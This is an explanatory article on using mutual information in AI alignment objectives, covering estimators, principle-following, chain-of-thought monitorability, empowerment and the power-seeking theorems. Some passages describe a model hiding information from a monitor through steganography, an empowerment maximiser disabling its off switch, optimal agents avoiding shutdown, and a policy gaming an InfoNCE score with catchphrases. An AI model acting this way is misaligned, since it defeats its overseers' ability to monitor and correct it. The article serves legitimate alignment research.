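# Mutual information as an objective in AI alignment

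## Mutual information and the choices behind an objective that uses it

The mutual information between two uncertain quantities X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. The idea comes from communication engineering, where X is the signal that goes into a telephone line and Y is the signal that comes out.

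Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have borrowed mutual information for different purposes. Some use it to measure how much power an agent has, or to train assistants that leave a person's options open. Others use it to get a language model to follow written principles, or to check that the reasoning a model displays is related to its answer. In each case, they write mutual information into an objective, the number that training raises or lowers. What such an objective rewards depends partly on general facts about mutual information and partly on a few choices its designer makes.

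### Entropy and a noisy yes/no channel

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured uncertainty by entropy. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Among n possible outcomes the entropy is largest when all are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ n, so a person who might hold any of eight goals with equal probability presents an observer with three bits of uncertainty. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one has learned Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

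I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Suppose a person asks an assistant yes/no questions. The true answer X is "yes" half the time, and the assistant's reply Y is right 90% of the time whether X is "yes" or "no". Before the reply, the person has one bit of uncertainty. After hearing "yes", they should be 90% confident that the answer is yes, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The reply therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about X.

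That is less than the 0.9 bits one might have guessed, and Shannon used a similar case to explain why. A line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles 1% of them transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver cannot tell which symbols are wrong. If we subtracted only the errors, a line so noisy that its output is a coin flip would count as transmitting 500 bits a second, although it transmits nothing. In the assistant's case, the 0.469 bits lost per question are the least that an observer who saw both truth and reply would have to send the person on a side line so that they could correct the errors.

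An equivalent formula works from the probabilities of pairs:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. The truth "yes" and the reply "yes" occur together with probability 0.45, compared with 0.25 under independence, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.848. The truth "yes" and the reply "no" occur together with probability 0.05, compared with 0.25, which gives −2.322. The average of these two logarithms, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is again 0.531. The logarithm for a single pair is called the pointwise mutual information. *PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026) uses it to score engagement in conversation, so a stock phrase that would fit any context scores about zero. Objectives that reward a language model one response at a time need this kind of single-pair score.

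The formula is symmetric in X and Y. It measures dependence and is silent about which variable, if either, causes the other.

### Channel capacity and conditioning

The figure of 0.531 bits rests on the assumption that "yes" and "no" are equally common truths. If nine questions in ten have the answer "yes", the same assistant transmits only 0.211 bits per question, because the person could mostly have guessed. If the answer is always "yes", it transmits nothing. The accuracy is 90% throughout. Roweis (2006), in *Channel Capacity*, separates the two ingredients: the channel's error probabilities, which the sender has to accept, and the distribution of inputs, which the sender can choose. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of inputs can produce:

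C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

For a symmetric yes/no channel with error probability f, H(Y|X) equals H₂(f), the entropy of a coin with bias f, whatever the input distribution. The input distribution therefore affects the mutual information only through H(Y), which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both inputs are equally likely. The capacity is then C = 1 − H₂(f), which is 0.531 bits for f = 0.1. Shannon proved that suitable coding can send information at any rate below capacity with an arbitrarily small probability of error, and that no coding can do so at rates above capacity.

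To reach capacity, a sender may need to use some inputs more often than others. Roweis also works out the case of a channel that always delivers one symbol correctly and corrupts the other with some probability. When that probability is 40%, capacity is 0.407 bits, and the sender reaches it by using the reliable symbol 59.1% of the time. Maximising mutual information favours inputs whose effects are easier to distinguish, regardless of what anyone wanted to send.

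This matters for alignment because empowerment, a standard measure of an agent's influence, is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its future states. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress that the maximising behaviour in this definition is used to score a situation, not to predict what the agent will do. Effective empowerment drops the maximisation and uses the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour.

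Many objectives also hold some third variable fixed. Conditional mutual information is what remains between X and Y once one knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Conditioning on a third variable Z can raise or lower mutual information. Let Z record whether the assistant erred on the present question. The record alone gives no information about the true answer X, but together with the reply Y it determines X exactly, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit, whereas I(X;Y) was 0.531 bits. Now let Z be the assistant's reply and Y what a colleague hears of it over a bad phone line. Someone who has the original reply learns nothing more about X from what the colleague heard, so I(X;Y|Z) is zero.

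Most of the objectives for language models discussed here use conditional mutual information. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) want the mutual information between prompt and answer to be near zero given the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. If a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, some information has reached the answer without passing through the reasoning, and the conditional mutual information is positive.

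Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use a different conditional quantity, the mutual information between output and chain of thought given the prompt, and they want it high. They show that, for any property of the output an overseer might care about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, this quantity equals the information the chain of thought provides about that property plus the information it provides about the rest of the output once the property is known. An objective can therefore raise the total without changing the part the overseer cares about.

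### What processing and renaming do to information

Suppose Y depends on X only through an intermediate variable Z, a situation written X → Z → Y. The data-processing inequality is then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

No processing of Z can add information about X. *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient* (Kinney and Atwal, 2013) illustrates this with the game of telephone, in which the third child's words depend more strongly on the second child's than on the first's. In the running example, if the colleague's bad line also flips 10% of the replies, the colleague hears the wrong answer 18% of the time (two flips cancel out), and the information about the truth falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits.

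The condition on the chain fails when a person steers a robot towards a goal by watching what happens and adjusting, because their actions then depend on earlier states as well as on the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the plain inequality does not apply here. They replace it with a version built on directed information, which counts only influence that runs forward in time.

A second general fact follows from the first. Relabelling invariance is the fact that renaming the values of a variable one-to-one leaves its mutual information with anything else unchanged. Let f be such a renaming. The proof takes two lines:

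One can compute f(X) from X alone, so I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Since f is invertible, one can also recover X from f(X), so I(X;Y) ≤ I(f(X);Y). The two quantities are therefore equal.

The same argument applies to Y, so an assistant that always says the opposite of the truth transmits one bit per question, as many as an assistant that always tells the truth. An assistant that is wrong 90% of the time transmits 0.531 bits, the same as one that is right 90% of the time. A listener who knows that the assistant is always or usually wrong can reverse its replies.

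This suited Shannon, who wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem" and noted that the receiver can in principle undo any distortion that never maps two signals to the same one. Alignment researchers, unlike telephone engineers, often cannot count on someone at the receiving end to do this. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a keyboard whose keys have been randomly permuted. Each key still produces one character, so the mutual information between keypress and character is unchanged, though most people would find the layout much harder to use. The paper's remedy assumes that users give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, which a suitably chosen mutual information can then detect.

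Mutual information also counts information in a code that is hard to break, because it measures whatever an ideal listener could extract. Anwar and colleagues observe that a model could hide information in its reasoning by steganography (concealing one message inside another). The mutual information would then be high, but a practical monitor, a model that reads the reasoning to judge the output, might still miss the hidden information.

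### Why designers choose the quantity

The main attraction of mutual information as an objective is that it needs no labels. Reddy and colleagues wanted to train an interface, such as one for a prosthetic limb, without knowing the user's task or asking what each command was meant to do. They could still record commands and their effects and measure how strongly the two depended on each other. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information: Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model so that its responses depend more on the constitution, or written set of behavioural principles, that it has received. The usual methods need people or another model to judge which of two responses is better, but this method needs only principles, queries and a model whose responses already depend at least weakly on the principles.

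Mutual information also applies to any pair of variables. Kinney and Atwal note that the two can be of different types, so one may be a number and the other a category or a long vector. A designer can measure the dependence between a page of principles and a paragraph of text, or between a skill number and a robot's position, without needing a common scale.

Mutual information is positive whenever two variables are dependent, whatever the shape of the relationship. For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let Y be X². X determines Y completely, and their mutual information is 0.918 bits, but their ordinary correlation is zero. *MINE* (2018) introduced a neural-network estimator of mutual information, tested it on a straight line, a cubic and a sine curve with added noise, and reported that the estimate did not depend on which curve produced the data.

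Mutual information is hard to compute because its formula requires the joint distribution of both variables. No one can write down that distribution for text or robot trajectories, so training relies on estimates. The generality of mutual information is also a drawback, because it counts every kind of dependence between the variables, including useless kinds.

### Three choices

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues sort mutual-information objectives for agents by three choices: which two variables the objective relates, who holds the latent variable, and whether training maximises or minimises their mutual information.

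The choice of which two variables to measure mutual information between determines what counts as success. Empowerment uses the mutual information between actions and future states, neither of which includes a goal. Goal revelation uses the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events that follows from pursuing it, so influence over things irrelevant to every goal adds nothing.

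The latent is the hidden variable that an objective ties to behaviour, such as a skill code, a person's goal or a set of principles. Whether relabelling invariance does harm depends on whose latent it is. In skill discovery, an agent with no assigned task draws its own code numbers, practises a behaviour under each, and tries to make each code recognisable from the states it visits. Swapping skills 3 and 7 does no harm. But relabelling can do harm when the latent is a person's goal, because an assistant that reliably brings coffee when the person wants tea serves them badly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues formalise this point in a theorem about scrambled interfaces.

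Changing the sign of the mutual information term can reverse an objective's purpose. In 2018 work cited by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Strouse and co-authors add the information that an agent's behaviour carries about its goal if the agent should share its intentions, and subtract it if the agent should hide them.

Two other families of objectives fit the same scheme. An information bottleneck objective preserves the information an internal representation holds about a target and penalises the information it retains about the input. Peer prediction is used when nobody can check the truth, and it rewards people or models for their reports by comparing each report with those of others. Guo and colleagues trace one version, which maximises mutual information between the agents, to Kong and Schoenebeck in 2018.

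| Objective | Variables coupled | Who holds the latent | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | an agent's actions and its future states | no latent | maximise |
| Skill discovery | skill code and states visited | the agent | maximise |
| Assistance through empowerment | a person's actions and future states | no latent | maximise |
| Interface learning | a user's commands and the resulting changes of state | the user, whose task is hidden | maximise |
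| Goal revelation | a person's goal and the course of events | the person | maximise |
| Sharing or hiding intent | an agent's goal and its actions or states | the agent | maximise to share, minimise to hide |
| Following written principles | constitution and response, given the query | the trainer, who supplies the constitution | maximise |
| Information bottleneck | representation and target; representation and input | the model that forms the representation | maximise the first, minimise the second |
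| Peer prediction | one agent's report and another's | each reporter, who has private information | maximise |
| Faithful reasoning | prompt and answer, given the chain of thought | no separate latent | minimise |
| Monitorable reasoning | chain of thought and output, given the prompt | the model, which writes the chain of thought | maximise |

Success at one of the two reasoning objectives at the foot of the table does not guarantee success at the other. For example, one part of an answer might depend on a choice the model makes in its chain of thought, and another part on a hint in the prompt that the reasoning leaves out. The reasoning then carries a good deal of information about the answer once the prompt is given, and the prompt still carries information about the answer once the reasoning is given. Training could raise the first quantity further without changing the second.

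## How mutual information is estimated in training and what the estimate adds

Computing I(X;Y) for text requires the probability of a response y given a constitution x and a query, and the probability p(y) of that response averaged over every constitution the trainer might have supplied. A language model gives the first exactly, as the product of the probabilities of successive tokens (word fragments). The second can't be computed exactly because there are too many possible constitutions to sum over. Barber and Agakov (2003) describe the general problem in *The IM Algorithm*: the entropy of the output is hard to compute because the output mixes the effects of all inputs. Robot trajectories are harder still, because the probability of a path given a skill code depends on physics that the designer can usually only sample. Training therefore uses estimates, usually lower bounds, which introduce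 their own biases.

### A decoder that guesses the latent

Barber and Agakov's bound uses a decoder, a second model q(x|y) that takes the outcome y and assigns a probability to each value of the latent x. Let E stand for the average over pairs that actually occur together. Then

I(X;Y) = H(X) + E[log p(x|y)]
= H(X) + E[log q(x|y)] + E[log ( p(x|y) / q(x|y) )].

The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

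I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|y)].

The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. For the assistant whose yes/no replies are right 90% of the time and carry 0.531 bits, a decoder that gives each reply a 90% chance of being right recovers all of them. If the decoder gives each reply a 70% chance, the bound is 0.363 bits. At 99% it is 0.323 bits, because the occasional wrong reply then lowers the bound so much. At 99.99% it falls to −0.33 bits, although mutual information itself can't be negative.

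Barber and Agakov hold the decoder fixed while adjusting the process that turns x into y, then hold that process fixed while refitting the decoder, and repeat. In alignment work the process is the policy, an agent's rule for choosing actions or a language model's distribution over responses. When the designer draws the latent x, as with skill codes, H(X) is a known constant and does not affect training. Barber and Agakov also show that raising the bound raises a lower limit on the average log-probability of reconstructing x correctly. In effect, the policy earns reward for behaviour from which the decoder can recognise the latent.

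Estimating mutual information with a decoder works well when the latent is one of eight skill codes, but is much harder when it is a page of text, because the decoder has to spread probability over every page someone might have written.

### InfoNCE and its ceiling

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, turned the decoder's open question into a multiple-choice one. Their method, InfoNCE, hides the true x at a random position in a list with K − 1 others drawn independently. A critic, which is a scoring function s(x,y), gives every item on the list a positive score, and the estimate is

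I_NCE = E[ log ( s(x_true, y) / ( (1/K) Σ s(x_j, y) ) ) ],

where the sum runs over the whole list, including the true item.

This is the decoder bound again, with the true x's position in the list as the latent. The position has entropy log K, so the estimate cannot exceed log K. It also cannot exceed I(X;Y), because y helps locate the true x only to the extent that y depends on x. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, were the first to prove that InfoNCE is a lower bound on I(X;Y), and noted that p(y|x) is an optimal score.

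Suppose a model writes one response under constitution A and another under constitution B, and that its own probabilities serve as scores:

| | Probability under A | Probability under B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response written under A | 0.08 | 0.02 | log₂(0.08 / 0.05) = 0.678 bits |
| Response written under B | 0.01 | 0.09 | log₂(0.09 / 0.05) = 0.848 bits |

The estimate is the average, 0.763 bits. If training drives the two mismatched probabilities to zero, each ratio becomes 2 and the estimate reaches its maximum of 1 bit, which nothing else the model learns can raise. With sixteen constitutions, the maximum is 4 bits. A response with probability 0.08 under its own constitution and 0.002 under each of the other fifteen scores 3.54 bits.

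The true mutual information may be far higher than the estimate. If there are 1,024 equally likely constitutions and the response always reveals which one was used, the mutual information is 10 bits, but a two-way comparison gives an estimate of about 1 bit and a sixteen-way comparison about 4. Even a comparison among 1,024 random draws gives only about 9.2 bits, because the true constitution often appears more than once. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues show that InfoNCE with a perfect critic measures a K-way version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of mutual information, and they argue that it should not count as an estimator of mutual information (*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, 2025).

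### How much a finite sample can establish

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proved that no bound can escape the ceiling while keeping a general guarantee. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and reports a number that, for every possible distribution, is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then, for N of at least 50 and any distribution, the reported number is at most 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits with probability at least 96%. With a million samples, the procedure can certify at most about 47 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take around 90 trillion samples.

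In the proof, someone collects N responses and the uncommon ones never repeat. There may be astronomically many possible responses, or only a few times N², and the two cases produce nearly indistinguishable samples. A procedure that is safe in the second case has to give a small estimate, so it gives a small estimate in the first case too. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof of a more optimistic claim in *MINE*, that a polynomial number of samples is enough.

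The theorem does not cover estimators without the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose training one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's average loss from the first's. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They tested it on artificial data with 153 bits of mutual information, using batches of 128 samples and tuning every method with the right answer known. Their estimator gave 150 bits, MINE gave 50, and InfoNCE stopped at 7, which is exactly log₂ 128. On real text, they estimated 55 bits between a sentence and its translation and 120 bits between two related news articles. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a sixteen-way comparison can register only a small part of the dependence between two texts.

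Bounds without InfoNCE's ceiling tend to be unstable. Poole and colleagues compared InfoNCE with a bound due to Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, which is correct on average when the critic is perfect but varies widely from batch to batch. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the variance of this second bound grows exponentially with the true mutual information. By their formula, when the true mutual information is 14 bits and the batch holds 64 samples, the estimate has a standard deviation of at least 23 bits, even with a perfect critic. Poole and colleagues built a family of bounds that trades bias against variance, but none of the methods they tried was both accurate and stable when mutual information was large and batches were small. For training, an accurate gradient matters more than an accurate estimate. Poole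 and colleagues found that InfoNCE-like bounds gave better gradients when both the batch and the mutual information were small.

Some alignment objectives minimise mutual information. A lower bound is unsuitable for these, because training can reduce it by making the critic less able to detect the dependence, while the dependence remains. Poole and colleagues describe an upper bound that requires knowing p(y|x). Its simplest form leaves the true item out of the average in the denominator. For the four probabilities in the table, this form gives 2.58 bits and the lower bound gives 0.763, so the gap can be wide.

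Newer estimators are not always more accurate than older ones. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) tested several on language-model representations of film reviews. When the true value was about 2.1, its own method gave 2.01 and InfoNCE gave 1.64. But on representations from the older model BERT, where the true value was about 1.5, InfoNCE was closer (1.41 against 1.22). *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found no method best overall. Simple nearest-neighbour methods are still the most accurate on small, low-dimensional problems, and bounds trained with a critic still need exponentially more samples as the true value rises. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) offers a routine for detecting failure, which repeats the estimate on subsets of the data, checks whether it drifts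 with sample size, and reports a confidence interval.

### Tighter bounds and worse representations

Maximising the estimate often works even though the estimate is far from the true mutual information. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues investigated why in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), using images of handwritten digits. They cut each image in half, passed the top and bottom halves through separate neural networks called encoders, and trained the encoders to maximise the estimated mutual information between their outputs. They then tested whether a simple linear classifier could identify the digit from the encoded top half. Such a classifier was right about 85% of the time when given raw pixels.

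One experiment used only invertible encoders. Invertible relabelling does not change mutual information, so its true value stayed the same throughout training. The estimate still rose, and so did the classifier's accuracy. Since the true value could not have guided learning, the improvement must have come from the estimator's bias towards certain encodings. Another experiment trained an invertible encoder to make the digits hard to classify. Its encodings also preserved all the mutual information, but a classifier did worse on them than on raw pixels.

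The next experiment varied the critic. A flexible neural-network critic gave a tighter bound than a simple bilinear one (a weighted sum of products of the two encodings), but its representations barely beat raw pixels, while the bilinear critic's were clearly better. The bilinear critic could reward only a simple form of dependence, which the classifier happened to be able to use.

Later work supports the view that much of the benefit credited to mutual information comes from the designer's choice of critic and comparisons. Ryu and colleagues repaired InfoNCE by adding a case in which no item on the list is the true partner. This sets the scale of the critic's scores and makes the estimates much more accurate, but it did not improve the learned representations. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) analyse a related objective that rewards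 agreement between two altered copies of an image. They prove that it keeps the features most stable under the alterations, and that the representation supports a later task only to the extent that those features can express the task's answer. If the alterations change colours, a representation of faces might keep the smile and lose the hair colour.

### When the policy produces the samples

In the digit experiments the images were fixed, but in alignment training the policy writes the samples and can change them in ways that raise the estimate. Suppose the InfoNCE score of a model trained on sixteen constitutions climbs from 2 bits to 4. Its responses may have come to depend on the constitutions in the way the trainer hoped. Or the model may have learned to open each response with a catchphrase peculiar to its constitution. The catchphrases make the responses easy to tell apart, so the score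 reaches its ceiling without any change in the advice. After that, better adherence to the constitutions cannot raise the score.

The estimate can also rise when the policy has not changed. In the yes/no example, moving the decoder's credence from 70% to 90% raises the bound from 0.363 to 0.531 bits, although the assistant's replies stay the same. With a fixed decoder or critic, a valid bound cannot exceed the true mutual information on average, but faulty sampling can make the estimate too high. Tschannen and colleagues drew batches in which all pairs shared a random component, and InfoNCE then exceeded the true mutual information. Responses to a single prompt form the same kind of batch, because every pair shares the prompt. Such a batch suits an objective conditional on the prompt, but it can overstate the unconditional mutual information.

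The policy often serves as the critic. Poole and colleagues point out that p(y|x), when known, can replace a learned critic, and a language model already computes that probability. Fränken and colleagues' loss for following principles compares the model's own probabilities, and some rewards for reasoning use them to score one sampled response at a time. This avoids training a separate critic and, when the responses are freshly sampled from the policy, gives InfoNCE its optimal scoring function. But each update changes both the responses and their scores, and there is no separate model to check what kind of dependence has increased.

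In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on the editorial policies of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. They used InfoNCE scores computed from the model's own outputs as an auxiliary loss, as a tie-breaker in the reward and as the measure of how strongly the outputs encode the policies' principles. A rise in that measure is weak evidence of success because training optimizes closely related scores. They also report gains on outside tests, of 6.9 points on the science questions of GPQA and 12.1 on TruthfulQA. These gains are better evidence that the models improved, though neither test measures adherence to editorial policy.

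### Asking a language model for the probabilities

Another approach is to prompt a separate language model for probability estimates. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) estimates pointwise mutual information, log P(y|x) − log P(y), by prompting for each term. For example, in a word-association study, 94% of people given "shove" answered "push", which makes up 0.05% of answers overall, so the pair scores 10.9 bits.

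For the first term, their method shows the model a short list of candidate answers, as InfoNCE does, but adds the option OTHER. Without this option, the model has to divide all its probability among the listed answers, which inflates the probability of each. For the second term, the base rate, the prompt includes a few examples from the dataset but no frequencies. They tested the method on 500 pairs from each of three datasets, with human answers as the ground truth: word associations with 10,469 possible responses, Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, and sentence pairs with three logical labels. The table gives rank correlations between the estimates from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and the human figures, where 1 means identical ordering.

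| | Word associations | Emotions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(y\|x), closed list | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| P(y\|x), with OTHER | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Pointwise mutual information, prompted base rates | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Pointwise mutual information, true base rates | 0.88 | 0.65 | about the same |
| True base rates alone | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

OTHER helps most where the list covers the smallest share of possible answers. For the full quantity, prompting separately for P(y|x) without a list did about as well on the first two datasets, where poor base rates were the main obstacle. The 0.70 for word associations is below the 0.86 in the bottom row, which someone who knew the true base rates could reach by ranking the rarest answers first, without looking at the cue word. On emotions, adding the model's conditional estimates to the true base rates made the ranking worse. The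 sentence pairs are the best evidence that the model can judge how x bears on y, because base rates don't help there.

Woodrow and Piech also tested the method on a task where no true values exist. An expert teacher summarised the work of 100 programming students, and the method scored each summary by how well it could be used to pick out that student's code from a set of attempts. It scored the expert's summary higher than a generic one in 88% of comparisons, against 81% for the closed list. Another method, which uses token probabilities taken directly from an 8-billion-parameter model, scored the expert's summary higher in 27% of comparisons, well below chance.

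Woodrow and Piech use these scores for evaluation, but one of their checks suggests caution about using them as rewards. They asked GPT-5.2 for the same 50 conditional probabilities ten times. The runs agreed closely with one another (0.86) but much less with the human data (0.43), and averaging the runs barely improved agreement with the human data (0.44). If a policy were trained on such scores, the same errors would recur at every step, and the policy could learn to produce text that the scoring model consistently overrates.

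## Empowerment and power-seeking in a single agent

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its future states. It was first studied in small simulated worlds with known rules, where researchers can compute mutual information exactly, without the estimators that text and robot trajectories require. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one quantity that could guide any organism or robot when it has no particular goal. Nearby sugar gives a bacterium more options, as high rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. The paper's rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

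For an agent in state s, n-step empowerment is

E_n(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S′|s),

where A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is what the agent's sensors register after the last of them. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, so each sequence works like a single symbol on a telephone line. The designer decides what the sensors register. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this decision as a matrix that selects which components of the future state count.

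### From reachable cells to bits

When every action sequence has exactly one outcome, H(S′|A) is zero, so empowerment is the maximum of H(S′), which is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

An agent on a square grid can move in four directions or stay put. It has 125 possible three-step sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the number of cells the agent can reach within n steps on open floor as 2n² + 2n + 1, which is 25 for three steps, or 4.64 bits. Beside a long wall the agent can reach 16 cells (4 bits), and from a corner only 10 (3.32 bits).

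The agent would achieve the maximum by picking one route to each cell and using all the routes equally often. If it chose every move at random, it would end up near its starting point too often, and its effective empowerment would be 4.25 bits. An agent that always walks north has an effective empowerment of zero, although its empowerment is still 4.64 bits.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, counting cells no longer works, and researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all sequences and computes, for each one,

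d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ],

where p(s′) is the probability of the outcome under the current mixture of sequences. A high d(a) means that the outcomes of a are distinctive. The algorithm multiplies each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and repeats. It stops when the estimate settles, at which point every sequence still in use has the same d(a), equal to the capacity.

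Suppose an agent on ice can either stay put, which always works, or step forward, which fails 40% of the time. This is Roweis's channel with one reliable symbol, and its capacity is 0.407 bits. If the two actions start out equally likely, d is 0.515 bits for staying and 0.277 bits for stepping. The first estimate of the capacity is their average, 0.396 bits. The update raises the probability of staying to 54.1%, which brings the next estimate to 0.403 bits. Further rounds converge to the capacity.

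The main computational burden is the number of action sequences, which grows exponentially with the horizon. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) used nine actions and five steps in a world of four rooms, giving up to 59,049 sequences from one cell. The algorithm usually needed only three or four rounds.

### What a maximiser would seek

An agent that maximises empowerment moves towards neighbouring states from which it can reach more distinguishable futures. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found five-step empowerment values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells. The positions with the highest values tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment: An Introduction* that the horizon matters a good deal. With one step,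 an agent in a tiny room can score as well as one in an open field. With 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach every cell from every other, so all positions score 6.64 bits and the measure gives no guidance.

Maximising empowerment often favours reversible actions. If an agent goes through a one-way door from open floor into a closet of four cells, its empowerment falls from 4.64 bits to at most 2. If its sensors register whether a vase is intact, breaking the vase rules out every future in which the vase is whole. But the objective gives reversibility no value in itself. An agent in the closet would take a one-way door into a large hall, and an agent that protects the vase also keeps the ability to break it.

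The measure also rewards control over things that nobody cares about. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid. When the box was fixed, five-step empowerment near it dropped from 5.93 to 5.86 bits because the box blocked some paths. When the agent could push the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now reach the same final position with the box in different places. This gain disappeared when they removed the box's position from the sensors. Similarly, an agent that can set eight indicator lamps in one action has 8 bits of empowerment from the lamps alone, more than it could get from being able to reach every cell in the maze.

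Uncontrolled noise does not have this effect. Suppose the agent on the open grid also senses a screen showing ten random bits. H(S′) rises from 4.64 to 14.64 bits, but H(S′|A) rises from zero to 10, so the difference is still 4.64. Noise that interferes with the agent's actions lowers empowerment, as slipping on the ice does. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent loses empowerment by interacting with another agent whose behaviour it cannot predict, so a maximiser keeps its distance. People are often hard to predict, so a maximiser could gain empowerment by avoiding them or making them more predictable.

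An agent that is off has only one possible future, whatever actions it might have sent to its motors, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. Klyubin and colleagues applied this to an agent that a predator has eaten, and Salge and colleagues describe the result as a natural drive to avoid death. The threat of being turned off also lowers empowerment. If someone will turn the agent off within three steps with probability one half, however it moves, its empowerment on open floor falls from 4.64 to 2.32 bits. Disabling the switch would bring it back to 4.64 bits.

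If the agent controls the switch itself, its empowerment instead rises to 4.70 bits, because "off" becomes a 26th outcome. An agent that maximises empowerment would prefer to have such a switch but would not press it. With a three-step horizon, it would ignore a shutdown due in ten steps until the shutdown was three steps away. Some researchers reward an assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own, so that it protects the person's options rather than its own.

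### POWER and the shutdown theorem

These conclusions apply to an agent whose objective is empowerment. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents with other objectives. They work with Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ as much as an immediate one. The optimal value V*_R(s,γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from s. Their measure averages it over a distribution D of reward functions:

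POWER(s,γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s,γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front turns a sum over time into an average per step. If each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has POWER 1/2, because the agent can only receive that state's reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it chooses has POWER 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. Individual power also considers many candidate goals, and measures how likely a person would be to attain each one.

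The theorem concerns what optimal agents do. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to shutdown and the right path leads to a room with two places, A and B, where it can stay. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward. There are six ways of assigning rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown, A and B. Shutdown is best in two of them, and going right is best in the other four.

The proof swaps the rewards of shutdown and A, which turns any reward function that makes shutdown strictly best into one that makes going right strictly best. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour going right as favour going left. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another, then, under further conditions on which states the agent can reach, the action with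 more options is optimal at least as often across the relabellings of any reward function. That action also tends to lead to states with more POWER. For agents that maximise average reward, they show that most relabellings favour avoiding a shutdown state when the agent could settle in several other states. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to die straight away, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

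The result does not follow trivially from the definition of POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 because the state with more POWER is usually a detour. They also stress that the theorem covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and that it does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

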